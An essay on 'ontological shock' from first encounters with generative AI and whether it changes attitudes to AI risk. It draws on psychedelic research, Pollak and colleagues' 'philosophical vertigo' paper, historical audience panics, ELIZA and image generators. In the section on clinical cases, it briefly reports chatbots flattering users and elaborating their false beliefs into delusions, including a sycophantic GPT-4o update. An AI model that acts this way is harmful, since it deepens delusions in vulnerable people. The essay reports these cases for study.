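# Shock at first encounters with generative AI, and whether it changes attitudes to AI risk

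## What "ontological shock" means, and how an effect on risk attitudes could be shown

Generative AI systems learn patterns from large collections of examples and use them to produce new text, images, sound or video. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that turn a written description into a picture or film clip. Their output can surprise even their developers, because developers do not program each ability directly. They train a system on a task, such as predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and then test it to find out what it has learned to do.

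Many users of generative AI remember a moment when its output exceeded what they thought a machine could do. Some writers call the effect "ontological shock", after ontology, the philosophical study of what exists. They mean a sudden disruption of a person's assumptions about what kinds of things exist, such as where the line between minds and machines lies. Some also expect the shock to make people take the dangers of AI more seriously.

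That expectation involves several steps, starting with a first encounter, which is the first time a person uses, or knowingly sees the output of, a system that exceeds what they thought machines could do. The output surprises them, the surprise makes them revise their picture of what machines are, and the revised picture changes their attitude to AI risk (what they believe and feel about harm from AI, and what policy they want). Any of these steps can fail, although the sequence sounds plausible. Even a person who revises their picture completely could end up less worried than before.

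Erik Davis, who writes about technology and the occult, describes how an encounter with generative AI led to alarm about its risks in *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023), published in his newsletter, Burning Shore. He had known the arguments about existential risk for years and had half dismissed them as Silicon Valley hype. Then he reviewed *Pharmako-AI*, a book that K Allado-McDowell wrote with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The book led him to read about AI risk, and about six months later he compared his state to the "bristling metaphysical alarm" of a drug coming on more strongly than expected. He could not imagine why anyone with real power over AI would not slam on the brakes.

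Katherine Dee, writing in The Spectator in May 2026, also revised her picture of machines, but drew a different sort of conclusion. She argued that people's attachments to artificial characters don't behave like attachments to fictions, and that we are coming to the end of a 300-year-old understanding in which only humans think and the rest of the world is dead matter. Someone could accept even so large a revision and still have no view on whether AI is dangerous.

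### Where the term comes from

*Navigating groundlessness* (Argyri, Evans and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "ontological shock" to the theologian Paul Tillich. In 1951 Tillich used it for what happens when a person confronts the "threat of non-being", the awareness that they will die and could also lose their identity or the meaning of their life. This can happen without any strange event. In a later book, summarised by the reference publisher EBSCO, Tillich offered courage as the answer and defined it as a being's affirmation of itself in the presence of that threat.

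An ontological shock would break what the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, in *The Divided Self* (1960), called "ontological security", a firm sense of one's own and other people's reality. This sense helps most people through the hazards of life, but Laing thought people with schizophrenia lack it. An experience that seems genuine and contradicts all earlier experience can threaten it. The sociologist Anthony Giddens later applied the idea beyond psychiatry, using the term for the everyday sense that one's experience is orderly and continuous, which a bereavement could damage in anybody.

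John Mack, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard, brought the phrase closer to its present use. His book *Abduction* (1994), which Psychiatric Times' *psychiatrist aliens and going native* ranks among the most controversial in the recent history of psychiatry, grew out of his therapeutic work with scores of people who reported being abducted by aliens. Some had hoped he could make the memory disappear with a pill or a clever interpretation. Mack used "ontological shock" for their astonishment on learning that other people had reported the same thing. A person can dismiss a strange experience as a sign that something is wrong with them until a stranger describes it too. If something similar holds for AI, hearing about other users' experiences may matter as much as using it oneself.

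Today the term appears mostly in research on psychedelic drugs. Argyri and colleagues started from a survey of 608 people who had difficulties lasting more than a day after taking one. They found a theme they called existential struggle in the written answers of 102 respondents, and drew their interviewees from that group, with 26 in the final analysis. They suggest that "ontological shock" fits best when the person finds too much meaning in the experience, which seems overwhelmingly significant and doesn't fit their earlier beliefs. Fifteen of the 26 described feelings of unreality or doubts about what was real. All 26 showed some form of shock or existential confusion, but we can't infer from this how common it is, because the researchers had selected them for it.

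The interviews are more informative about how people's beliefs changed afterwards. Eight people moved from a materialist and atheist outlook to a spiritual one, and four gave up their earlier idea of God for something more mystical or magical. Two moved from spiritual seeking towards science and scepticism, and four lost their faith in psychedelics. One interviewee began the COVID-19 pandemic as an atheist dominatrix and ended it taking vows as a Buddhist nun. Shock of this kind makes people question their beliefs, but the conclusions they reach depend on what else is going on in their lives, and 24 of the 26 interviewees had significant personal difficulties beforehand.

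In *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences*, practitioners reported existential struggle and crisis more than any other difficulty, and ontological shock was a subtheme of it. The phrase has also spread beyond universities. Smith applied it to the accelerating emergence of AI in *Ontological Shock*, a filmed discussion for members of the philosophy site Integral Life.

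### Philosophical vertigo

The fullest account of ontological shock in connection with AI came in August 2026 from two psychosis researchers at King's College London and a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, put the shock inside a larger condition, a loss of stable ground that they call philosophical vertigo. It has three parts:

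1. Ontological shock, a rapid and often radical reassessment of what kinds of entities exist.
2. Epistemic destabilisation, in which people stop agreeing on who counts as an authority or a reliable witness and on what counts as evidence.
3. Affective saturation, a pervasive feeling that everything is urgent and meaningful because huge changes are about to arrive. The authors' word for this is "cuspiness".

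They concede that none of the three parts is new, but think this is the first time all three have occurred together and strengthened one another. They also use "ontological shock" more narrowly than the psychedelic literature does. They would call a wholesale revision of beliefs about reality "metaphysical shock", and they reserve "ontological shock" for disruption to a person's working model of which entities exist and where the boundaries between them lie.

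The paper argues that a language model has this effect, unlike a jet engine, because the model is only partly strange. It talks, so people use words like "understands" and "wants", and then cannot tell whether they mean them literally. A wholly alien object would not invite those words. The paper also connects this effect with an older story about human pride. Sigmund Freud listed the blows to that pride from Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis, each of which moved human beings away from the centre of things. Benjamin Bratton revived the list for AI in Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. He observed that some critics respond with anger, some with confidence that legislation and policy papers can control the technology, and others with despair at a coming catastrophe.

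Pollak and colleagues propose two routes into vertigo. The public route requires no contact with AI. They imagine a household that hardly uses it but hears advertisements for a new household companion, warnings about scams and faked recordings, and news of tasks that once took weeks and now take seconds. Each item slightly unsettles ordinary ideas about persons, machines, evidence and responsibility. When many of these ideas are unsettled at once, Pollak and colleagues argue, a person can no longer tell whether the world has changed or only the words for it.

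The private route is conversation with a chatbot. The paper treats a chatbot's output as testimony that a listener weighs in a Bayesian way, so the more reliable the source seems, the further a statement moves the listener's belief. A warm manner, a consistent persona and a memory of earlier chats may all increase that weight. The paper calls a change in one belief a "belief shift", and treats "epistemic drift", a slow change in how a person forms beliefs at all, as the greater concern. The two routes reinforce each other, since somebody who has heard serious people debate machine consciousness will more easily believe a remarkable conversation.

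Because drift is slower than shock, a study of first encounters could detect the shock and miss the drift entirely. The theory is also difficult to test. Vertigo, in this account, is a loosening of criteria that need not produce any particular new belief, and it may even appear as a surge of confident opinions. If both bewilderment and certainty count as symptoms, it is hard to say what a population without vertigo would look like.

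Their hypothesis about age is easier to test. They suggest that older adults grew up with a firm line between persons and machines, while younger people have lived with talking software since childhood. Some surveys show older groups using AI less and feeling more uncertainty or fear, and some show younger people more willing to attribute sentience to present systems. They infer that belief in AI minds may be more common among the young, while a change of mind is more upsetting for the old because their beliefs have to change more. They add that, according to emerging evidence, many people with AI-associated delusions are older than people usually are when psychosis first appears. They rightly leave all this to further research, because a survey of people's current beliefs could not show how upsetting it was to acquire them.

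Pollak and colleagues think that learning how language models work will mostly not stop people from responding to them as if they were agents. Users can learn that a model predicts the next piece of text and that, according to the "stochastic parrot" argument, a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. But humans evolved to detect agency, social cues trigger this tendency most strongly, and people respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines.

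They make the point precise with the Garland test, named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*. A machine passes if a user attributes consciousness to it while knowing full well that it is artificial. In a strong version, the user also understands the mechanism reasonably well. In the "anti-Garland" version, the machine keeps denying that it is conscious, and the user concludes that it is conscious and lying. They hold that current systems already pass the basic test for a significant proportion of users.

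The cited experiments give this moderate support. Labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive. In a study of invented AI products, people's knowledge of computers was not associated with a preference for humanlike descriptions of them. When researchers told children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities, the children felt just as close to it, but they saw it as less humanlike in some ways and trusted it less on some measures. The argument establishes that technical knowledge does not guarantee immunity, but such knowledge could still help a fair amount.

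The paper is conceptual, with no participants or measurements. It says that many people can clearly identify the moment when vertigo first hit, often during an early extended conversation with a language model, but it gives no count. The closest thing to a natural experiment it describes is from April 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Some members of online communities devoted to AI "awakening" date their own change of outlook to that period, but nobody has yet worked out how many people were affected.

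They rely instead on clinical cases in which chatbots endorsed and elaborated false beliefs until users developed grandiose or paranoid delusions, sometimes with no recorded history of severe mental illness. The outcomes ranged from isolation to hospital admission, suicide and homicide. They treat these cases as the visible extreme of a continuous range that runs through the general population. That may be right, but extreme cases alone can't establish that the range is continuous, and its milder end is still a conjecture. They do cite polling in which around 10% of adults believe that AI is already conscious, but they use it to argue that such a belief alone doesn't show that a person is delusional.

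Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Pollak and Morrin have received grant funding from OpenAI to investigate psychological harms associated with AI. It is unclear which way these interests would bias their work, because a company that sells chatbots has reason to dislike a paper about the harm chatbots do but may have some reason to like one about how much they resemble minds.

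The paper sketches three possible consequences. Shared reality may break up into countless pairs of one human and one machine, each pair with its own standards of truth. Subcultures may multiply, each with its own invented world. In the most hopeful case, institutions may reorganise around new common criteria. To encourage this third outcome, the paper recommends "philosophical corrigibility", meaning that people should be clear about what would change their minds. None of these futures is a forecast of how dangerous people will think AI is. The most developed theory of ontological shock from AI therefore describes the encounter, the surprise and the revised picture of machines, but barely addresses whether the revision makes anyone more worried about risk.

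### Expectation violation, awe and the problem of measurement

Two older ideas in psychology are more modest than ontological shock and easier to work with. One is expectation violation, the gap between what someone predicted and what happened. Researchers can measure it directly by asking people what they think a system will do, showing them what it does and comparing the two. It need not involve ontology. A translation program that turns out to be twice as accurate as expected violates an expectation without changing where people draw the boundary between minds and machines. Communication researchers who developed the idea for encounters between people also found that violations can be pleasant or unpleasant, and that someone who behaves better than expected can end up better liked than someone who merely meets expectations. If the same holds for AI, a large pleasant surprise might make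 people fonder of the technology.

Awe is closer to ontological shock. In a 2003 paper that shaped most later research on awe, Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt gave it two defining features. The first is vastness, which can be of physical size, power, fame or intellect. The second is a need for accommodation, a term from Jean Piaget's work on children's thinking, which means that people have to change their existing mental structures because the experience does not fit them. People may not manage this, and Keltner and Haidt thought this helped to explain why awe can be terrifying when they fail to understand the experience and enlightening when they succeed. They also listed themes that make one experience of awe feel different from another, including threat, beauty and exceptional ability.

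On this account, the same demonstration could produce fear in a person who senses a threat and admiration in one who sees a display of skill. One person may also feel both. The columnist Peggy Noonan, in *brace yourself for the ai tsunami*, described people watching the approach of AI "with awe and a resigned terror". A questionnaire that asked only about amazement would not measure the terror.

No published scale appears to measure ontological shock, but scales exist for related concepts. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* used a 13-item questionnaire on such matters as whether everything is physical and whether mind exists throughout nature. Participants completed it one week before a psychedelic ceremony, four weeks after it and again at six months. In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, participants sorted 30 statements, such as "Stars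 live in the sky", into the literally and the metaphorically true, which gives a score for mixing up categories. *Relationship between World Assumptions and Post-Traumatic Growth among Polish Cancer Patients* used the World Assumption Scale, which is meant for people who have been through a critical event. It has 32 statements on whether the world is benevolent and meaningful and whether the self is worthy. Of the three, this scale comes nearest to what Giddens meant by ontological security.

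These instruments record people's beliefs or how they categorise things. An investigator would have to infer shock from a change between two sittings, but people can also change their beliefs calmly. The psychedelic questionnaire is still a useful model for timing, because it is given both before and after the experience. Investigators can't reliably reconstruct afterwards what a person thought about machines before meeting one that talked, because people who were astonished may remember having been more sceptical than they were.

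Standard models of technology adoption help even less. The technology acceptance model of 1989 predicts use from people's beliefs that a system is useful and easy to use. A successor from 2003 adds the influence of other people and the practical conditions for using the system. The expectation-confirmation model of 2001 does include surprise, since users compare a system's performance with what they expected, and the result affects their satisfaction and their intention to keep using it. But all three models are designed to explain use, so they would miss the fear of a person who thinks a chatbot is superb and relies on it daily, but fears that its successors could kill everyone.

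### Which attitude is supposed to move?

"Concern about AI" covers at least four things, and a first encounter could shift one while leaving the rest alone:

- fear of the particular system a person has used;
- general sentiment, meaning how warmly or coldly someone feels about AI as a whole;
- expected harm to oneself, such as a lost job or a convincing fraud;
- belief that AI threatens humanity, together with the policy a person wants as a result.

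A system-specific attitude is a feeling about the particular system a person has used. It may also carry over to other kinds of AI, which psychologists call spillover. An eerie exchange with a chatbot might make someone wary of that chatbot but no more worried about military drones. Or the chatbot might come to seem less eerie with use, while the same person learns what it can do and starts to fear for their job. Surveys that report "more fear" among older people, like those behind the age hypothesis, could be measuring any of these reactions.

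Belief in a threat to humanity and support for a policy should be considered together, because the case for shock as a route to safety depends on both. But a person can have one without the other. The despairing critics in Bratton's essay foresee catastrophe, but despair gives people little motive to contact their representatives. Others may want strict rules because of fraud or unemployment and think talk of extinction absurd. Davis changed in both respects. He went from half-dismissing the threat to being alarmed by it, and then to wanting AI slowed down. His essay is a clear example of what the hypothesis predicts, though it is only one essay.

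### Why testimony cannot settle it

Vivid stories are retold more often than dull ones. Most readers of the psychedelic interviews, for example, will remember the dominatrix who became a nun and forget how the other 25 people fared. Pollak and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who argued that religious concepts spread when they break one or two ordinary expectations and keep the rest, as with a person who survives death or an agent without a body. Such ideas are strange enough to remember and familiar enough to pass on. A language model fits this pattern because it converses like a person but has no body or biography, and tales of machines that seemed alive had circulated since the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Pollak and colleagues also note that people in a state of heightened meaning tend to write a great deal about it, now with a chatbot's help. People who tried a chatbot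 and simply found it useful rarely write about it.

Accounts of first encounters also come to resemble familiar stories as people retell them. Davis observed that people turn to myth when a new technology affects them strongly, and his own essay mentions golems and the sorcerer's apprentice. A writer who chooses a story like these has already partly decided that the technology is dangerous, so a reader cannot tell how much of the alarm the technology itself caused.

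Another problem is selection, because people who try AI early already differ from those who do not. Davis, for example, had written a book called *High Weirdness* and lived in San Francisco among the people he was describing, so he was unusually likely to feel metaphysical alarm. Selection can also mislead in the reassuring direction. If enthusiasts sign up first, users will be less worried than non-users from the start, and a single survey could be misread as showing that use calms people down. A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, helps because it shows change within a person. It does not fully solve the problem, since people who were already warming to AI may be the ones who try it.

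The effect of news is even harder to separate from that of the encounter, because the two arrive at the same time. Between Davis's first reading of *Pharmako-AI* and his essay, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, the journalist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a widely seen talk on the dangers of AI. Davis discusses all of these events. He credits the book with starting his alarm, but he could hardly know how he would have felt in April 2023 if he had read it and not followed the news.

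Researchers would ordinarily separate the effect of using AI from the effect of news by subtracting the change in non-users' attitudes from the change in users' attitudes. This assumes that news affects both groups equally, but people who use AI probably read more about it. The result is also harder to interpret if people can experience a version of the shock without using AI, through headlines and relatives. Subtracting the change in non-users' attitudes would then remove part of the effect being studied.

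In a convincing test, researchers would ask participants before the encounter what they think machines are, and ask about each of the four attitudes separately. They would then randomly assign some participants to use the system, record any surprise as it happened, and repeat the questions weeks and months later, because a brief change in attitude is unlikely to affect what people want from government. Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot come closest to this design. They address selection and most of the effect of news coverage, since both groups are exposed to the same news, but they cannot test the effect of a first encounter on people who have already had one.

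## Earlier reports of astonished audiences: a film, a radio play and a chatbot

Nobody ran a comparable experiment on earlier media, but there are many stories of audiences overwhelmed by a new machine, and historians have checked some of the best known. A French film of a train and an American radio play about Martians both supposedly caused mass panic, but both panics are mostly legend. The third case is a 1960s computer program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its users left hardly any record, so we depend on what its builder wrote about them.

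### The Lumière train

Loiperdinger (2004), in *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, found no source from the time for a story that film historians had repeated for decades. In the story, the brothers Auguste and Louis Lumière showed a Paris audience a fifty-second film of a locomotive pulling into a station, and people ran because they thought it would hit them. The Paris police files contain no such incident, the brothers' published letters don't mention it, and the large literature on the screenings cites no press report of it.

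The Lumières showed their films in a basement with about 180 seats and steep stairs, and the next audience queued at the entrance during each show. A stampede there would have injured people, and the police and newspapers would have noticed, so the lack of records is stronger evidence than usual that none happened. The picture was also hard to mistake for a real train. It was black and white, about eight feet wide and flickered heavily, and the only noise came from the projector rattling behind the audience. The dates are wrong too, because the first commercial show, in December 1895, included no train film, and Louis Lumière did not shoot the well-known version until the summer of 1897.

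Loiperdinger traces the legend to a figure of speech. Félix Regnault, reviewing the show for a Paris magazine in May 1896, wrote that the locomotive grew immense, "as if it were going to crush the audience". He then complained at length about jitter and glaring spots. The president of the Vienna Photographic Society described the effect in almost the same words. Read without the "as if", these descriptions sound like reports of real fright. Some exhibitors encouraged the idea, and one New York hall stationed paramedics with a stretcher at the door as a publicity stunt.

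One man who was there, Gustav Schönwald, did describe people fleeing. He had worked as a projectionist in Berlin in 1896 and gave his account in 1916, when comic films had been telling the same story for fifteen years. Loiperdinger treats the account as a joke that had turned into nostalgia. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about one man's memory. According to Movies Silently's *The Countryman and the Cinematograph (1901) A Silent Film Review* (2022), scholars still debate whether the legend contains any truth and, if so, who panicked.

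The film historian Tom Gunning better explains what most viewers felt by comparing it to riding a roller coaster, which gives riders the sensation of falling while they trust the engineering to keep them safe. According to GSell's summary of his argument, early audiences took an active part in the illusion, and the apparatus amazed them at least as much as anything it showed. The projectionist began with a still image, familiar from magic-lantern shows, and then turned the crank to make it move. Viewers could gasp at this without believing they were in danger, and they could hardly have enjoyed it if they had believed that.

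The most disturbed witness was the young Maxim Gorky, who saw the films at a Russian fair. He imagined the train turning the audience into "a ripped sack full of lacerated flesh", then dismissed it as a train of shadows. The silent grey life on the screen depressed him. It seemed to carry a vague and sinister warning, and he wondered whether it hinted at life in the future. His reaction is much closer to ontological shock than anything in the legend, because he was uneasy about what sort of thing he was looking at. Other people who saw films of this type reacted quite differently. Regnault wanted longer reels, and a Dresden journalist was sorry that the film ended before a man on the platform could kiss the woman he was meeting.

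Parisians kept coming, and the Lumières' takings rose from 600 francs a day at the start to as much as 4,000 by April 1896. Nobody surveyed these customers, so we can't know whether the films changed their view of machines or of the future. The best clue to how long the astonishment lasted may be a comic film that the British film-maker Robert Paul made in 1901, in which a countryman runs away from a train on a screen. The film is only funny to people who are already used to moving pictures.

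### The War of the Worlds

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars. The broadcast began as a programme of dance music, interrupted by news bulletins about explosions on Mars and then a landing in New Jersey. CBS announced four times during the hour that it was a play. The next morning's New York Times, quoted in Snopes' *War of the Worlds*, reported "a wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners, including families in Newark who ran outside with wet towels over their faces.

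The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic backing in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). According to Time's *Radio*, his team estimated that 6 million people heard the broadcast, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened. The last two figures fit a survey by the American Institute of Public Opinion, in which 28% of listeners said they had believed the bulletins and about 70% of those believers said the programme had frightened or disturbed them.

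The estimate of 6 million listeners is the weak point, as the media historian Michael Socolow explained in a 2008 essay reproduced in Serendip's *Notes Towards Day 27 (Tues, Apr. 24)*. The institute asked its questions six weeks after the broadcast, by which time newspapers had made it famous, and 12% of respondents claimed to have heard it. That would mean almost 12 million listeners, but slightly fewer than 4 million people had listened to the same series a week earlier. Cantril chose a figure in between. He conceded that some people might have heard so much about the programme that they reported hearing it, but he argued that many others were too ashamed to admit their fright, and so treated the survey's result as a minimum.

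The sample for Cantril's interviews is a worse problem. His team talked to 135 people, all from New Jersey, whom the interviewers had found through their own enquiries. The team knew that the broadcast had upset more than 100 of them. Cantril admitted that the sample was not representative, but he used their stories throughout the book. Snopes also quotes Socolow and fellow historian Jefferson Pooley, who complained that Cantril counted people who were merely "disturbed" or "excited" as having panicked.

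The critics' own numbers may also be unreliable. In Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* (2018), Pooley and Socolow cite a survey by the C. E. Hooper ratings company in which 98% of Americans were listening to something else or to nothing. But ten years earlier, Socolow had written that Hooper did not rate the programme because it had no sponsor. He told WNYC Studios that nobody really knows how many people heard it.

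If the audience was about 4 million and the survey's proportions were right, nearly 800,000 people would have felt frightened or disturbed, which is a large number even if there was no panic. But an audience of that size would also mean that two thirds of the people who claimed to have listened had not, which would make their answers about how they felt very unreliable.

CBS had sent out its own questionnaire within a day, which was much better timing than six weeks. Frank Stanton, the executive who wrote it, concluded that most Americans had missed the show and that those who heard it took it as a prank. However, *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) reports that the network never published the data. It also reports that Stanton suspected CBS would be accused of stirring up the population, so the network had good reason to hope for a calm audience.

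Pooley and Socolow's best-known explanation, in an article excerpted in Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, is that newspapers reported a panic to show advertisers and regulators that radio, which had taken much of the papers' advertising during the Depression, was not fit to deliver news. Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the Skies* (2013) replies that this rivalry was nearly over by 1938, and that editors ran the story because it was a great story. Wanting to run a great story seems a sufficient motive, and it also explains the poor reporting, which could simply have been done in a hurry. Princeton researchers went through about 12,000 articles looking for frightened people to interview and got no more than half a dozen interviews, because the papers had named almost nobody. The Long Island Daily Press did better by telephoning 50 people that evening. Four had the programme on, and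 none of them was upset.

The researchers had their own reasons to find something dramatic. Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed the Princeton radio project, needed publications to get its grant renewed, and the project internally called this research the "Mass Hysteria Study". Even so, one of its ideas is still useful. Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners within weeks of the broadcast, noticed that it mattered whether people tested what they had heard against other evidence, which she called "checking up". Some looked out of the window or tried another station. Time reported that, among listeners who at first took the play for news, those who had been to college were twice as successful at discovering the truth as those who had only finished grade school.

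Many of the listeners frightened by the radio play had tuned in late, and a large share of them thought that Germany was attacking, not Martians. The Munich crisis a month earlier had accustomed them to urgent bulletins from Europe. These listeners could be terrified without changing any belief about what kinds of beings exist.

The most direct evidence of what listeners did comes from their letters. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 of them, and Socolow gives the results in *Fake News and False Memories*, his review of Schwartz's book for Reason. Six writers said they had fled their homes, and at least thirteen more had been ready to. Pooley and Socolow later drew on this work to write that fewer than 50 Americans had been panicked enough to run outside. The letters can't establish that limit, because they come from people who chose to write, and someone who had run into the street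 to escape a play might well have kept quiet about it. They do suggest that flight was rare, but milder fear was more common. Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, quotes a twelve-year-old boy who enjoyed the broadcast but had to turn it off because it frightened his mother and sister.

The letters also show how a scare can turn into a demand for policy. More than 600 people contacted the Federal Communications Commission, the new regulator of American broadcasting, and about 60% of them complained. Some wanted it to punish Welles or prevent such programmes in future. But most of the letters Schwartz read were about other people, particularly the danger of a gullible public. In *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an extract from his book published by Salon, Schwartz writes that the broadcast frightened only a small fraction of its audience, and that the newspaper reports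 then set off a much larger alarm about radio and democracy. The alarm had little effect in the short run. The commission made no official complaint against CBS, and Welles's company gained a sponsor.

Reports of mass shock are evidence about the people who make them as well as about audiences. This applies to AI, where journalists, companies and safety campaigners can all benefit from stories about astonished users. Readers are also inclined to believe these stories because, as the sociologist W. Phillips Davison pointed out, people tend to think others are easier to persuade than themselves. But sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Some people were certainly afraid at home in 1938, and proof that crowds did not run through the streets doesn't establish how many.

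### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his program ELIZA in a 1966 paper. A user typed a sentence and the program typed a reply. Its most famous script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients largely by reflecting their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

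The program looked for keywords, which the script ranked by importance. The highest-ranked keyword in a sentence determined which template the program used to split the sentence and which it used to build a reply from the pieces. In a simplified, invented example, a user types "My sister never listens to me". The program finds "my", keeps the words that follow, changes "me" to "you", and adds a stock opening to produce "Why do you say your sister never listens to you?" If the user's next sentence contains no keyword, the program types "Please go on" or brings back something it has stored, such as "Earlier you said your sister never listens to you". The program has no information about what a sister is and would treat "My glorb never listens to me" the same way, but a user could easily mistake its reference to an earlier sentence for attentiveness.

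In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum expected that a plain explanation of how a program works would dispel its magic. But in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that extremely short exposures to a relatively simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called the tendency to read understanding into a program's output the "ELIZA effect".

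"Delusional" is a strong word for what Weizenbaum observed. The secretary left no account of her own, and she may have wanted to keep her typing private from her employer, as people do with a diary, without believing that the program understood her. Weizenbaum also recalled that when he proposed to record everyone's conversations with the program, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. These stories show that people confided in ELIZA even when they knew it was a program, but they don't establish what people believed about it. Weizenbaum published no measurements of their opinions of computers before or after they used it.

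Weizenbaum's view of computing demonstrably changed, but there is no record that his secretary came to share his new view. He had written ELIZA, so its replies could not have surprised him. He was startled by how other people responded, and his colleagues disturbed him as much as his users did. Some psychiatrists proposed that a similar system could treat several hundred patients an hour, and other people believed that he had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. He spent much of the following decade working out his objections, which also owed something to his childhood in Nazi Germany and his opposition to the Vietnam War. By 1976 he was arguing that computers should not do the work of a therapist or a judge, even if they became able to.

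## Convincing pictures and video, 2022 to 2026

ELIZA's users left hardly any record of what they felt, but many people who encountered the image generators of 2022 described their reactions in public. They reported two kinds of surprise. Some people are amazed that a machine could make such a picture, and may start to wonder what will become of artists, or what people can do that machines can't. Others mistake a picture for a photograph, learn that the scene never happened, and start to wonder which other photographs to believe. The same image can cause both reactions, but they lead people to demand different things.

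### How a prompt becomes a picture

The best-known image generators of 2022 were OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which all used a method called diffusion. Developers collect an enormous number of captioned pictures. They add random speckle, known as noise, to a picture and train a neural network to estimate what they added, using the caption as a clue. They repeat this with pictures at every noise level, from slightly grainy to pure static. The network gradually learns what dogs, beaches and oil paintings tend to look like, because that knowledge helps it tell the picture from the noise.

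To make a new picture, the program runs the process from the other end:

1. It converts the user's description, or prompt, into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the words.
2. It fills the canvas with random noise. A "seed" number fixes the pattern, so the same seed, prompt and settings should produce the same picture again.
3. The network estimates which part of the canvas is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of it.
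4. The program repeats the third step, often dozens of times. Broad shapes appear first and details later.

Many generators also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program multiplies the difference. If the estimate at one point in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a multiplier of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. The picture then fits the description more closely, but the results are less varied. Video generators such as Sora apply the same method to many frames together, which helps a face look the same as it moves.

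People don't need training to notice when image and video generators improve, as they would to appreciate a better mathematical proof. Most people have looked at faces, hands and moving bodies all their lives, and can spot something wrong within a second or so. Viewers also react to single mistakes, so a portrait of someone with six fingers on one hand looks ridiculous, while one from a slightly better program passes for a photograph. Steady technical progress can therefore look like a sudden leap. But a gain in realism is weak evidence about what AI can do elsewhere, because a program that produces a flawless picture of an operating theatre may be unable to plan an operation.

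### A prize in Colorado and a hearing in the Senate

Jason M. Allen, who ran a tabletop game company, tried Midjourney in the summer of 2022 and became obsessed with it. "I felt like it was demonically inspired," he told the New York Times. Roose (2022) reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that Allen had a local shop print one of his hundreds of images on canvas. He entered it at the Colorado State Fair under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and it won the digital art division and $300.

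Allen's account of his first encounter is among the closest to ontological shock, and it led him to a sweeping conclusion. "Art is dead, dude," he said. "It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." But he didn't want anyone to slow the technology down. He thought the ethical question was how people used it, and he urged artists to get over their objections. He then spent three years fighting the US Copyright Office for rights in the picture as its human author, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*.

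The fair's two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program. Both later said they would have given Allen the prize anyway, though by then they had reason to defend their decision. The following year, the fair began requiring artists to disclose any use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

Other artists were angry, and many objected to how the programs had been trained. The digital artist RJ Palmer pointed out that developers had used the work of living artists, and wrote, "This thing wants our jobs". Among these artists, Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on *Doctor Strange* and other Marvel films, gave the fullest first-hand account when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, dates her first encounter to April 2022, when she found a website of synthetic pictures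 imitating named artists, some of them her friends. She was interested at first. But when she contacted her friends, none had heard of the site, and its operators ignored requests to remove artists from it.

About four months later, when the larger generators were becoming popular, she looked into how companies had built them and was horrified to find that the training data included almost all her own work. She could not have learned this by looking at the pictures. One collection, LAION, held 5.8 billion pairs of images and text taken from the web. Users had typed the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski into generators about 400,000 times by December 2022.

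Ortiz did not come away with a higher opinion of machines either. She told the senators that AI is "really just human intelligence, repackaged", and that a model can't create anything it has not already seen. Her second claim is too strong if taken literally. A study she cited put close reproductions of training images at about 1.88% of output, and even if that was an underestimate, as she noted, a great many pictures were not copies. Her testimony still matters for the link between shock and risk, because she had a low opinion of the technology but was greatly alarmed about its effects. She became concerned without first revising her view of machines, the step that is supposed to lead from surprise to concern.

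Ortiz and other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt. She asked Congress to make companies disclose their training data and get artists' permission before using their work. She also warned that nurses, teachers and accountants could be next, so her worry had spread from image generators to AI in other occupations, though it was still about livelihoods and consent. She was writing more than a year after the events and had a lawsuit to win, so she may have remembered being more horrified than she was. But she had no obvious reason to invent her initial interest, which was less useful to her case.

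### The Pope's coat

On 25 March 2023, a picture of Pope Francis in a stylish white puffer coat spread across social media. A man named Pablo Xavier had made it with Midjourney. Three days later, in a newsletter from the journalism institute Poynter (2023), the writer admitted to having scrolled past the mangled hands and mentioned the coat at home as if it were real. Nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an online poll by the science communicator Hank Green had also believed the picture. The respondents chose to take part, so the proportion among the general public could be quite different.

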